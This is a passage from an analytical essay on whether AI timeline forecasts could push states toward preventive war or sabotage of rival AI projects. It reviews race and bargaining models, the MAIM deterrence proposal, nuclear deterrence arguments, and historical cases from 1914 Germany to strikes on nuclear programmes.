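Delaney says that more common knowledge about AI capabilities would probably reduce the chance of war, but that a country might also become more worried as it learned more about its rival's progress. Powell makes a related point about Britain in the late 1930s. As the government learned more about Hitler, it became more certain that he was an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy, and war became more likely.

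In the worked example, the effect of accurate information depends on what the rival believed beforehand. Suppose China puts the chance of the shift at 20%, just below the break-even point, and then learns for certain whether the shift is coming. It would not have attacked without the information, but now it attacks in the 20% of cases where the shift is coming. If China had started at 30%, it would have attacked without the information, and now it attacks only 30% of the time. Accurate information therefore lowers the risk of attack from a government that was already alarmed enough to fight, but raises the risk from one that was not, such as a government that dismisses superintelligence as science fiction. A published scenario is also much less reliable than the perfect information in this example, so it may alarm a government without being right.

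Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue for transparency in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, a rising state chooses whether to build up its power, and it won't try if its rival would see the attempt and attack. War happens when the rival can't see clearly and attacks on suspicion, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. On this view, inspections would do more for peace than silence about timelines. But transparency only deters a build-up if the threat to attack is believable, which it may not be between nuclear powers.

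Information can also do harm without any attack. In the first formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams can each move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the model shows that teams may take fewer precautions, making disaster more likely, when they know too much about a rival's progress. If a forecast shows two governments nearly level, they could also cut precautions, even if neither ever considers using force.

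### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use similar reasoning against Americans who want to race to superintelligence. The case for racing rests on the assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to bring a serious risk of war, because a rational and informed China would see the American project as a threat to its survival.

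China might try a limited attack instead of all-out war, using cyber weapons, conventional missiles or possibly small nuclear weapons to destroy enough American infrastructure to remove the lead. China might gamble that the United States would hold back, since it would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. In the worked example, China would be betting on a low *c*.

Katzke and Futerman think the United States could race to superintelligence without a significant risk of great-power war only if its rivals haven't understood what superintelligence means, it can hide its progress from them, or they expect to win. They find none of these conditions promising. If China hasn't understood what superintelligence means, they say, the United States has nobody to race against. Enormous data centres and their energy use are hard to hide. And China would expect to win only in a race so close that neither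 side had time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem either, because it would stop China from keeping up by stealing American research and so give it more reason to attack.

Published scenarios bear most directly on whether China recognizes the strategic stakes of superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman criticize supporters of an American project for giving China and Russia reason to worry, citing Amodei's hope for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". But China's leaders could take superintelligence seriously enough to fund research on it and still think a decisive American advantage too unlikely to fight over. The government that put the chance at 10% in the worked example held this position.

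Katzke and Futerman hold that superintelligence would be decisive only if military capability leapt ahead very quickly, because otherwise rivals would keep up. But if the leap is sudden, China may see little sign of it until it is too late. A state that wanted to strike in time would have to act on a prediction, which makes forecasts more important to their argument than they acknowledge. The RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says it is hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. IAPS, however, expects China to track American AI closely and well. If so, China's leaders will have better evidence than anything a think tank publishes, and published scenarios will matter less.

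Katzke and Futerman's remedy is an agreement not to build superintelligence. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and a state that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice for any state that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also hold back, so even quite poor verification could be enough. But this result depends mostly on the assumed payoffs. A government that expected to control its superintelligence, and to dominate afterwards, would value racing alone at much more than 2.

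Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to verify a state's compliance may also reveal secrets that weaken it. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be an easier case than most, because the necessary data centres are visible from outside and a state could keep them separate from its other military computing.

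### Models of a pause and of a race

Roussel and colleagues ask when a pause would serve each state's own interests. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for both. If the states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable once each state thinks losing control of superintelligence would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. A mutual race is also stable up to a ratio of about 8.9, so between those two ratios the outcome depends on trust. Above about 8.9, each state would pause even if its rival raced.

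In the model, certainty also encourages racing. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the threshold for a stable pause from 1.6 to about 0.8. Greater uncertainty here means that luck plays a larger part in deciding who wins the race, so extra speed helps less. A forecast can be very confident about the year without estimating how much luck matters, so this result doesn't show that confident forecasts make a pause harder to achieve. The model also has no option to attack, so it can't show whether a state that was losing the race would turn to force.

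Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models hostile action in a series of games between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the simplest game sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse or AI that escapes control. The result fits the calculation that, when a state can delay a rival at little loss to itself, sabotage becomes worthwhile long before war does.

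*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) contains the model that deals most directly with timelines. In each round, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and AGI may or may not arrive. If it does, a country that accelerated alone has a better chance of the larger prize, but both countries bear the added danger. If it doesn't, each country earns that round's ordinary returns on its AI investment.

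Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the returns from normal development then matter more. Suppose a state that accelerates alone makes a net gain of 1 if AGI arrives in that round, but normal development brings 0.25 more than accelerating if it doesn't. Restraint is then stable only if the chance of AGI arriving in a round is below 20%. If a forecast convinced both governments that AGI was close, it would push them into a race.

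The same formula can also give the opposite result. Suppose both governments believe the danger outweighs the prize, so accelerating alone would bring a net loss of 1 if AGI arrived but a gain of 0.25 in each round until then. Restraint is then stable only if the chance of arrival is above 20%, so an early date discourages racing. The effect of a near date therefore depends on whether governments are more afraid of losing the race or of the AGI it might produce.

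## Security analysts' assessments: would an AI lead be decisive, and could an attack stop it?

In the bargaining models, an expected loss of power leads to war only if the loss is large and an attack could prevent or delay it without intolerable harm to the attacker. Security analysts have tried to judge whether AI is likely to meet these conditions. For the United States and China, much depends on whether each could still destroy the other's cities with nuclear weapons after AGI arrives. If so, the government that comes second may lose money and influence, but it is much less likely to be destroyed.

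### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

A nuclear deterrent works only if some weapons survive an attack, the launch order reaches them and the warheads get through. AI might help an attacker prevent each of these. Aschenbrenner conjectures that better sensors could locate the weapons and mass-produced interceptors could stop the warheads. Cyberattacks might disable the command systems that carry the order.

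In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety, and Adam Khoja, a researcher there, mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons. But they think speed matters more than any one weapon, because a state with vastly better AI could keep developing and fielding new weapons faster than its rivals.

James Fearon, whose theory of preventive war the last section described, disagrees. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To do so, it would have to enable either a strike that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

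A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at almost the same time. If a rival has 300 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, three would survive on average, and the chance that none would is only about 5%. For a 95% chance of destroying all 300, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.98% against each. The rival can make the task harder by adding decoys.

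The attacker also couldn't test the plan. A first strike would happen only once, so engineers couldn't find and fix faults through daily use, as they can with an air traffic system. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as intended. Fearon doesn't see how even a superintelligence could give a leader a reliable estimate of the odds, because simulations would rest on assumptions that nobody could check. Edward Geist, whose 2023 book Fearon cites, goes further and argues that no computer could combine the sensor data well enough.

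A cyberattack on the command system might disable every weapon at once, so the arithmetic about separate weapons doesn't apply. Fearon expects countries to respond by isolating these systems more strictly from outside networks and by using codes printed on paper. The damage would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

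Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would be even harder than a perfect first strike. Missiles that change course unpredictably, mixed with decoys, could overwhelm it. A country that no longer trusted its missiles could also deliver nuclear weapons in other ways, such as by sea. Russia's work on a long-range nuclear torpedo seems to have come partly from worries about American missile defence.

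North Korea's small nuclear arsenal makes it fairly secure against invasion, even though its economy is tiny and it has only 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's. The United States has far larger forces but hasn't been able to make Kim Jong Un stop developing nuclear weapons. Fearon concludes that even massive economic growth from AGI wouldn't let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which size and strength count, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A leadership fighting for its survival would probably accept more risk than a rival that merely wanted to dominate it.

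The argument is most open to challenge on timing. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state with superintelligence to act before its rivals can develop countermeasures. But new weapons take time too. Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and armed forces that have learned to use it. A rival would probably have some warning before the weapon was used.

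Some danger would remain even if no first strike could fully succeed. If AI made a first strike more likely to succeed, the threatened state would hurry to build more weapons or change how it deploys them, which could itself be risky. Fearon thinks a planned first strike would still be unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. He also finds it plausible that AGI would be more destabilising if it came sooner, because panicked responses would be more likely. He is writing about AGI's actual arrival, but leaders could also panic about an arrival they only expect.

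### What leaders believe

Fearon's argument can reassure leaders only if they accept it. Mueller, in the same volume, thinks decision-makers' beliefs about the rate of progress towards AGI matter more for deterrence than the actual rate. Patell and Guest likewise think mistaken fear could raise the risk of attack.

How a forecast describes AGI could therefore matter. Fearon observes that if people may assume AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, they can imagine endless threats and no protection against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on it immediately, everywhere, by force if necessary. A navy can at least examine a scenario's claim that AI will find submarines and improve its defences, but it cannot do the same for unspecified superweapons.

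Mueller advises the country leading the race not to oversell the military potential of AGI if its rival feels insecure. He doubts that the American government could do much to moderate expectations, because companies and individuals influence them more and have reason to make large claims, which attract investment. Officials in Beijing may discount such claims as sales pitches, but a warning from forecasters with no product to sell may be harder to dismiss.

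### When an attack would look worthwhile

A government that believes in the threat still has to decide whether force would help. Clark quotes four variables from Burdette and Demelash that help answer this: the expected shift in power, how effective preventive action would be, its cost, and how inevitable conflict seems.

The bargaining models suggest that a large shift is most dangerous if it is also fast. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND predicts that superintelligence will emerge gradually, sooner in some fields than in others, and that many of its benefits will take years to become usable. If so, no single moment would offer a chance of total dominance. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. They add that a country with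 a temporary lead would have less reason to take drastic action because it would be unsure how large its lead was or how long it would last. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree because they think a country that fully automated AI research could soon leap far ahead.

An attack's effectiveness depends mainly on how long it would delay the target's AI development. Bombing a data centre destroys expensive chips, but the researchers keep their knowledge and may have other computers. Mueller notes that the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively. But Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that companies can't easily put them underground. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the largest new sites to become high-value targets. If the most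 advanced work happens at a few such sites, an attacker doesn't have to destroy the whole industry.

Even a successful attack might not be worthwhile. Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS paper on deterrence, counts sabotage as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months. With the invented numbers from the last section's example, a six-month delay would justify even cheap sabotage only if leaders saw at least a 72% chance that the shift was coming next year.

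The risk of escalation depends on the method of attack. A missile attack on the other country's homeland could lead to nuclear war. Mueller is sure that smaller or more ambiguous attacks could stay below some threshold for nuclear retaliation, but neither side can be certain where that threshold is. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI industry in return may not deter an attack. A state that is losing the race might welcome an exchange in which both sides lose their AI projects, because the leader would lose more.

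Burdette and Demelash also count conflict as seemingly inevitable when leaders expect a rival to make excessive demands once it is stronger, even if they don't expect a war. Chinese leaders could point out that the United States has sometimes tried to overthrow governments that challenged its interests. But Delaney notes that even a dominant United States might decide that overthrowing China's government wasn't worth it. A confrontation would divert American resources from rapid growth at home, sacrifice trade, and put American cities at risk if any Chinese nuclear weapons survived.

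Burdette and Demelash think leaders might gamble on war if they believed both that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them and that they could prevent this by force without starting a general war. Both conditions are hard to meet together, which fits their conclusion that war is unlikely. Published scenarios mostly affect the belief about the threat.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

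Some analysts hope that rivals' incentive to attack can help keep the peace. In March 2025 Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under MAIM, rivals would respond to a bid for dominance with sabotage, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to physical attacks on data centres if those failed.

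Delaney points out that the proposal combines a prediction with a recommendation. The prediction is that frightened states will sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not anyone approves. The recommendation is that states make the sabotage more orderly by discussing which projects they wouldn't tolerate, agreeing on gradual steps of escalation and eventually allowing inspections.

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction. During the Cold War, each superpower could retaliate after an attack, so neither had a good reason to attack first. Under MAIM, states instead threaten to act first, which Mazarr thinks reverses the logic of the Cold War.

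Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), early critics, objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that an attacker would face too many targets, no clear threshold and unreliable intelligence. Mazarr's essay repeats these practical objections. Even a credible threat might not deter, because a state would lose about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it destroyed. Mazarr and his colleagues feared that each government would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and might attack because of a false alarm.

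Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence. They argued that states would be tempted to sabotage each other on poor information anyway, and that discussing limits in advance would make mistakes less likely. They propose fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AIs builds the next generation, as a threshold, but they don't think deterrence needs a precise one. For example, American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has taken down the American power grid even though the generals haven't specified how destructive an attack would have to be.

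Hendrycks and Khoja say a state that raced on regardless would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If it also refused to negotiate, its rivals would have ample evidence of hostile intentions.

The comparison with the power grid is imperfect because everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas a company can hand its research over to AI gradually, inside its own buildings. Amodei has already written that AI helps build its successors, and an outsider can't tell from the size of a data centre how much of the work people still do. Delaney warns that the United States could expand its computing in steps too small to provoke a response.

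Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing about milder forms of sabotage. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology, and military cyber units routinely prepare to disrupt it. Neither activity requires an agreed threshold to begin, so cyberattacks on AI projects are much more likely than missile strikes.

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply also shows how public statements could influence a rival. As evidence that governments should fear automated research, they quote Amodei's remark that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" and cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year or a month. They argue that states can't base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. If governments reason this way, a forecast could encourage sabotage even if they think it is probably wrong. But Hendrycks and Khoja also assume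 that Chinese analysts already understand AI's strategic importance as well as American analysts do, in which case one more scenario would make little difference.

### What Beijing would have to believe

Delaney breaks the MAIM prediction into three claims, treating the United States as the leader and China as the possible saboteur:

1. China expects that if the United States alone builds superintelligence, the Communist Party will fall or China will cease to be a great power.
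2. China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months.
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney gives these claims probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming the earlier ones are true, so the chance that all three are true is about 25%.

The combined probability of the two claims about China alone is about 42%. This includes successful campaigns of cyberattacks or untraceable sabotage, methods Delaney considers much likelier than missile strikes. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance of war, and it is compatible with Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely.

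China might fail to see the threat. According to Delaney, influential people there seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Even if Chinese spies followed every technical development in American laboratories, analysts in Beijing could misjudge the consequences, because the technology has no precedent. A sudden breakthrough might also leave China no time to react, but Delaney thinks China would probably notice in time if the intelligence explosion lasted months or years.

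Even a frightened China might hold back because it feared escalation or expected to keep up by stealing American models, although a chip shortage could keep it from making full use of them. Missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would also be a radical break with normal practice, and Chinese officials might not rethink their policy in time. Delaney thinks such attacks would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

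These figures suggest a rough upper limit on a publication's effect. A scenario bears most directly on whether China expects to lose its power or its government. If it removed all doubt about that, the probability of effective Chinese sabotage would rise from 42% to 60%. A real publication would probably have a much smaller effect. But leaders who were more certain of the threat might also be readier to act on it, which would raise the limit above 60%.

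Delaney's analysis also implies that people who think a race to superintelligence would probably end in disaster might want to alarm Beijing, because Chinese threats could force both countries to slow down. Delaney lists raising China's concern about such a race among the policies that would suit supporters of MAIM. People who are more afraid of nuclear war would rather reassure China.

Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage, since it can't otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in that position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models.

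### Data centres in the Iran war

In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, calls the strikes the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then listed dozens of other possible targets, including Microsoft and Google sites.

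The strikes show that a much weaker state can reach an American company's data centres abroad, and they make it harder to claim that data centres are off limits in war. However, they are poor evidence about preventive attacks, because Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun and so had less to lose from escalation than China would have in peacetime. Iran also hit sites in neighbouring countries, not in the United States.

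### Ways to lower the incentive

Mueller groups the ways to discourage preventive attacks into three approaches, which he calls "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward".

Under "protect and preempt", a country makes attacks less likely to succeed by defending, hiding, hardening or duplicating its facilities. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading AI development over many well-protected data centres so that it doesn't depend on a few vulnerable ones. Most of the cost comes before any attack, and an attacker can still target whatever remains unprotected. Mueller includes preemption because a country can also protect itself by destroying its rival's means of attack, but if the United States or China did this to the other, it could start the war it was trying to prevent.

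Threats of retaliation may cost less, because the United States and China already maintain powerful armed forces, but such threats do little to deter untraceable sabotage. A government can make its threat more believable by stating exactly what would trigger retaliation, but this also shows the rival how far it can safely go.

A country could share technology or be more open about its work to reassure a rival and make peace more attractive than an attack. Mueller doubts this will work well between Washington and Beijing in the near term, since each tends to notice whatever confirms its suspicions about the other.

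The approaches can also conflict. A well-protected data centre is harder to sabotage, but rivals may see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want governments to avoid protective measures that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr, by contrast, makes resilience the centre of his alternative to MAIM. He would combine it with formal promises between states not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. As Mazarr expects, a rival might give up on sabotage if it had no hope of succeeding. But if it saw the protection being built, it might also attack before the work was finished.

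*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to avoid disaster however the race turns out, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also argues for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy. A government confident that it could survive coming second would have much less reason to act on an alarming forecast. China could build the same confidence without trusting any American promise.

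Patell and Guest ask how the United States, as the leading country, could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. The commitment problem takes two forms. In the power-shift problem, a penalty that would restrain the United States today seems trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. In the type-shift problem, a new president takes over, or the same one becomes more ambitious once dominance is within reach.

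Because of these problems, some of the usual ways of showing good faith don't work. A state can often prove its sincerity by making a sacrifice that an insincere state would refuse to make. But an aggressive United States would make the same sacrifice and break its promise later, because it would gain even more than a peaceful one from not being attacked before it had its advantage. A penalty that applies only if the country breaks its word is more promising, but would have to outweigh everything an aggressive government could gain from dominance. One speculative version is an escrow, in which the United States would hand over valuable assets and lose them if it broke the promise.

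AI developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their systems should behave. If American AI reliably refused to help overthrow foreign governments, Washington couldn't use it for that purpose. But developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will refuse. China would also need to check that the restriction was real and that the United States had no secret system without it.

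Patell and Guest don't expect such measures to fully reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. If the rival doubts either point, they think a combination of smaller measures might be enough to keep it from attacking. Regular diplomacy would help with the type-shift problem by giving the rival fresh evidence of American intentions. But a forecast that made American dominance look certain would remove some of the doubt that the smaller measures rely on.

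## Historical cases of states that feared falling behind

Several governments that expected a rival to overtake or disarm them left records of how they responded. Some went to war, one launched an airstrike on a single reactor, and others argued for years and did nothing. Jack Levy writes in *Preventive War* that he can think of no war for which the wish to stop a rival's rise was a sufficient cause. The question for each case is therefore how much the expected shift in power contributed alongside other causes.

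### Germany in 1914

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia could finish mobilising. Russia was rebuilding its army after losing to Japan in 1905. A programme due for completion in 1917 would add about 40% to its peacetime strength, and new railways would carry the troops to the frontier faster, which would ruin the German timetable. According to Levy, the German generals were confident that for years to come they could beat Russia if it fought without France, but feared that by 1917 they might lose to both.

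In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Germany's enemies would be too strong in two or three years and that it should fight while it still could. Jagow recalled the conversation later, so hindsight may have sharpened his account. After a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June, the German government promised in early July to back Austria-Hungary against Serbia, knowing that Russia might intervene. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. Levy adds that German leaders insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, to shift the blame.

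Historians have argued for more than sixty years about why Germany went to war in 1914. Fritz Fischer held Germany mainly responsible, and thought that trouble at home and the belief that time was on Russia's side both pushed its leaders towards war. Marc Trachtenberg, in an essay debated on the historians' forum H-Diplo/ISSF, argues that Fischer read too much into his documents and that domestic pressure did not drive German policy, but he accepts the standard view that the war was preventive. Others think the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was gambling on a short Balkan war and hoped that Russia would back down. On that reading, fear of how strong Russia would be by 1917 made him readier to risk a European war over a crisis he had not planned, but did not make him choose one. An AI forecast could have the same effect. Chinese leaders who would never attack over AI alone might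 take more risks in a crisis over Taiwan if they thought their position was about to get worse.

The fear may have been exaggerated. Van Evera (1984) describes how Europeans before the First World War came to believe that attacking was much easier than defending. Alfred von Schlieffen, who wrote the German war plan, declared that "Attack is the best defense." If leaders think attacking is easy, a modest improvement in a rival's army can look like the difference between conquering and being conquered, so they overestimate the danger of falling behind. Claims that a few months' lead in AI would be decisive could mislead governments in the same way, if Fearon is right that nuclear powers are hard to disarm.

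### Japan in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the American government froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended the oil sales. Japan's reserves would last two years at most. In October the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, complained that the fleet was burning 400 tons of oil an hour. Japanese planners also knew how many warships the United States was building, and they expected their own fleet to shrink from about 70% of the size of the American one in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944.

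On 6 September 1941, a conference in the Japanese emperor's presence agreed to prepare for war and to decide by early October whether diplomacy had failed. At another conference on 5 November, Prime Minister Hideki Tojo said that Japan would become a third-class nation within two or three years if it sat still. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, though its leaders did not think they were likely to win a long war. Levy writes that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose advantage is growing, but he calls Japan an important exception. Its example is a reason to doubt that poor odds would keep China from acting.

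Dale Copeland, a political scientist, calls Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 a desperate preventive war. In his account, trade restrictions that began in the Depression convinced Japan's leaders that they would lose access to essential raw materials, and war seemed the lesser of two evils. The main objection is that Japan could have restored trade with the United States by leaving China, but its army refused. If that refusal was the real cause of the war, Japan's shrinking oil reserve explains the timing of the attack better than the decision to fight.

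### American debates about the Soviet Union and China

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders knew the monopoly would end. They were trying to keep a monopoly, a position that Burdette and Demelash consider relatively more dangerous. Gian Gentile, a military historian, writes that the idea of striking first became widespread. But it conflicted with a powerful American ideal of never striking the first blow, so leaders who favoured it were often cryptic about it.

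American intelligence had judged mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. By early 1950, according to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, the State Department official Paul Nitze thought the chance of war was "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn, before American officials had absorbed the Soviet test and the Communist victory in China. Between February and April he led the drafting of NSC-68, a secret strategy paper. Much like a timeline scenario, it estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough for a devastating surprise attack. NSC-68 considered preventive war but rejected it, and instead recommended a large and rapid military build-up.

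The American debate over preventive war went on for several years. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to secure peace, and the State Department disowned the remark. In September 1953 President Eisenhower asked in a private memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best available moment. At the end of 1954 his administration's statement of basic security policy ruled out preventive war.

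Historians disagree about why the United States did not launch a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. Some emphasise moral objections. Others point out that an attack might not have worked. A military committee reported in May 1949 that dropping atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun Western Europe in the meantime. The United States also had an alternative to attacking, because it could outbuild its rival. All three explanations are plausible, and the records don't clearly show how much each one mattered.

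China was a much weaker target. John F. Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would behave aggressively. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs among the options before him. In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out Nikita Khrushchev about acting against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of attack. On 15 September Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

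It remains uncertain whether Kennedy would have gone ahead had he lived, or was only exploring what the Soviet Union would accept. Nobody in Washington doubted that the bomb was coming, but the officials who decided in 1964 expected it to have smaller consequences. In the bargaining model's terms, they accepted the expected date of the shift in power but doubted its size.

### Strikes on nuclear programmes, from Osirak to Iran

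Israel has been the state most willing to act. In 1981 France was finishing a reactor for Iraq at Osirak, near Baghdad. Israeli officials expected it to start operating within months. Bombing it after that could spread radioactive material, so they treated the start-up date as a deadline for an attack. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The prime minister, Menachem Begin, said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have built three, four or five bombs and that Israel would have been lost.

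Begin faced a second deadline because Israel was to vote on 30 June and he feared that an opposition government would let the reactor start. Historians dispute how much the election mattered. They also dispute how dangerous the reactor was, since it was officially civilian and international inspectors were monitoring it. France refused further nuclear help after the raid, but Iraq went on to pursue enrichment in secret. American aircraft attacked the programme in the 1991 Gulf War but left some sites untouched because the United States didn't know about them.

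In 2007 Israel asked George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Bush thought the air force could do it easily, but declined because attacking without warning or announced justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor itself that September, and few governments complained. Fuhrmann reports that Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help to attack a South African nuclear plant but did not get it.

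Iran was a harder target because it had spread its programme over several sites. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack less likely than press coverage implied. They noted that only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities had taken place since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, and that Israel had already fought several wars against both countries. Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. They exchanged missiles and air strikes twice in 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The prediction failed, but it had relied on the absence of direct fighting, which ended before the attack.

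*Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran*, published by the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, compares the three operations. Israel needed one raid each against Iraq and Syria, and neither country retaliated. In Iran, Israel struck three nuclear facilities and other strategic sites over several days, and the United States also carried out strikes. Iran retaliated heavily against targets that included Israel's nuclear centre at Dimona. Israel's campaign against Iran began the day after Donald Trump's 60-day deadline for Iran to reach an agreement expired.

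The archives are closed, and the debate over motives has only begun. Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could have a bomb within months, while American intelligence had assessed in March 2025 that it wasn't building one. Israel had also damaged Iran's air defences in 2024 and badly weakened its Lebanese ally, Hezbollah. Israel may therefore have attacked as much because Iran was temporarily weak as because it was thought to be close to a bomb. The bombing didn't settle the conflict, and by March 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again.

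### Windows that passed quietly

In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow asked whether states attack when they have a temporary military advantage. He was writing while Americans argued about whether Soviet missiles had opened a "window of vulnerability" for the United States. The German case alone gives reason to doubt that states do this. Germany had a better chance in 1905 than in 1914, because Russia had just lost a war and was in revolution, but it did not attack. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century without going to war. Levy also mentions the 1930s, when Britain saw Germany rearming but expected the shift in power to be temporary and tried to buy time.

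Few people write books about wars that didn't happen, which biases the evidence. Suppose a century contains 200 windows, of which 10 lead to war, and 10 other wars start for unrelated reasons. Only 5% of the windows lead to war, but a historian who studies the 20 wars will find a window behind half of them and may conclude that windows are very dangerous. A government or forecaster needs the 5% figure, and calculating it requires a list of windows that includes the uneventful ones. Such a list is hard to draw up when, as Gentile found, the people who considered attacking avoided saying so.

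Copeland holds that major wars are usually started by dominant military powers that expect a steep decline. According to Levy, Copeland gives two reasons why the danger is greater when there are only two great powers. A declining state then has fewer potential allies to protect it later, and it can weaken itself in a war at less risk because no third power is close enough in strength to take advantage. The AI race between the United States and China looks more like this two-power case than like Europe in 1914. However, *Replication Data for: Unfair fights* summarises a finding that preventive conflict is more likely when the two states start out more unequal, and that a challenger catching up with a near-equal isn't especially dangerous. The worked example of preventive war was consistent with this finding.

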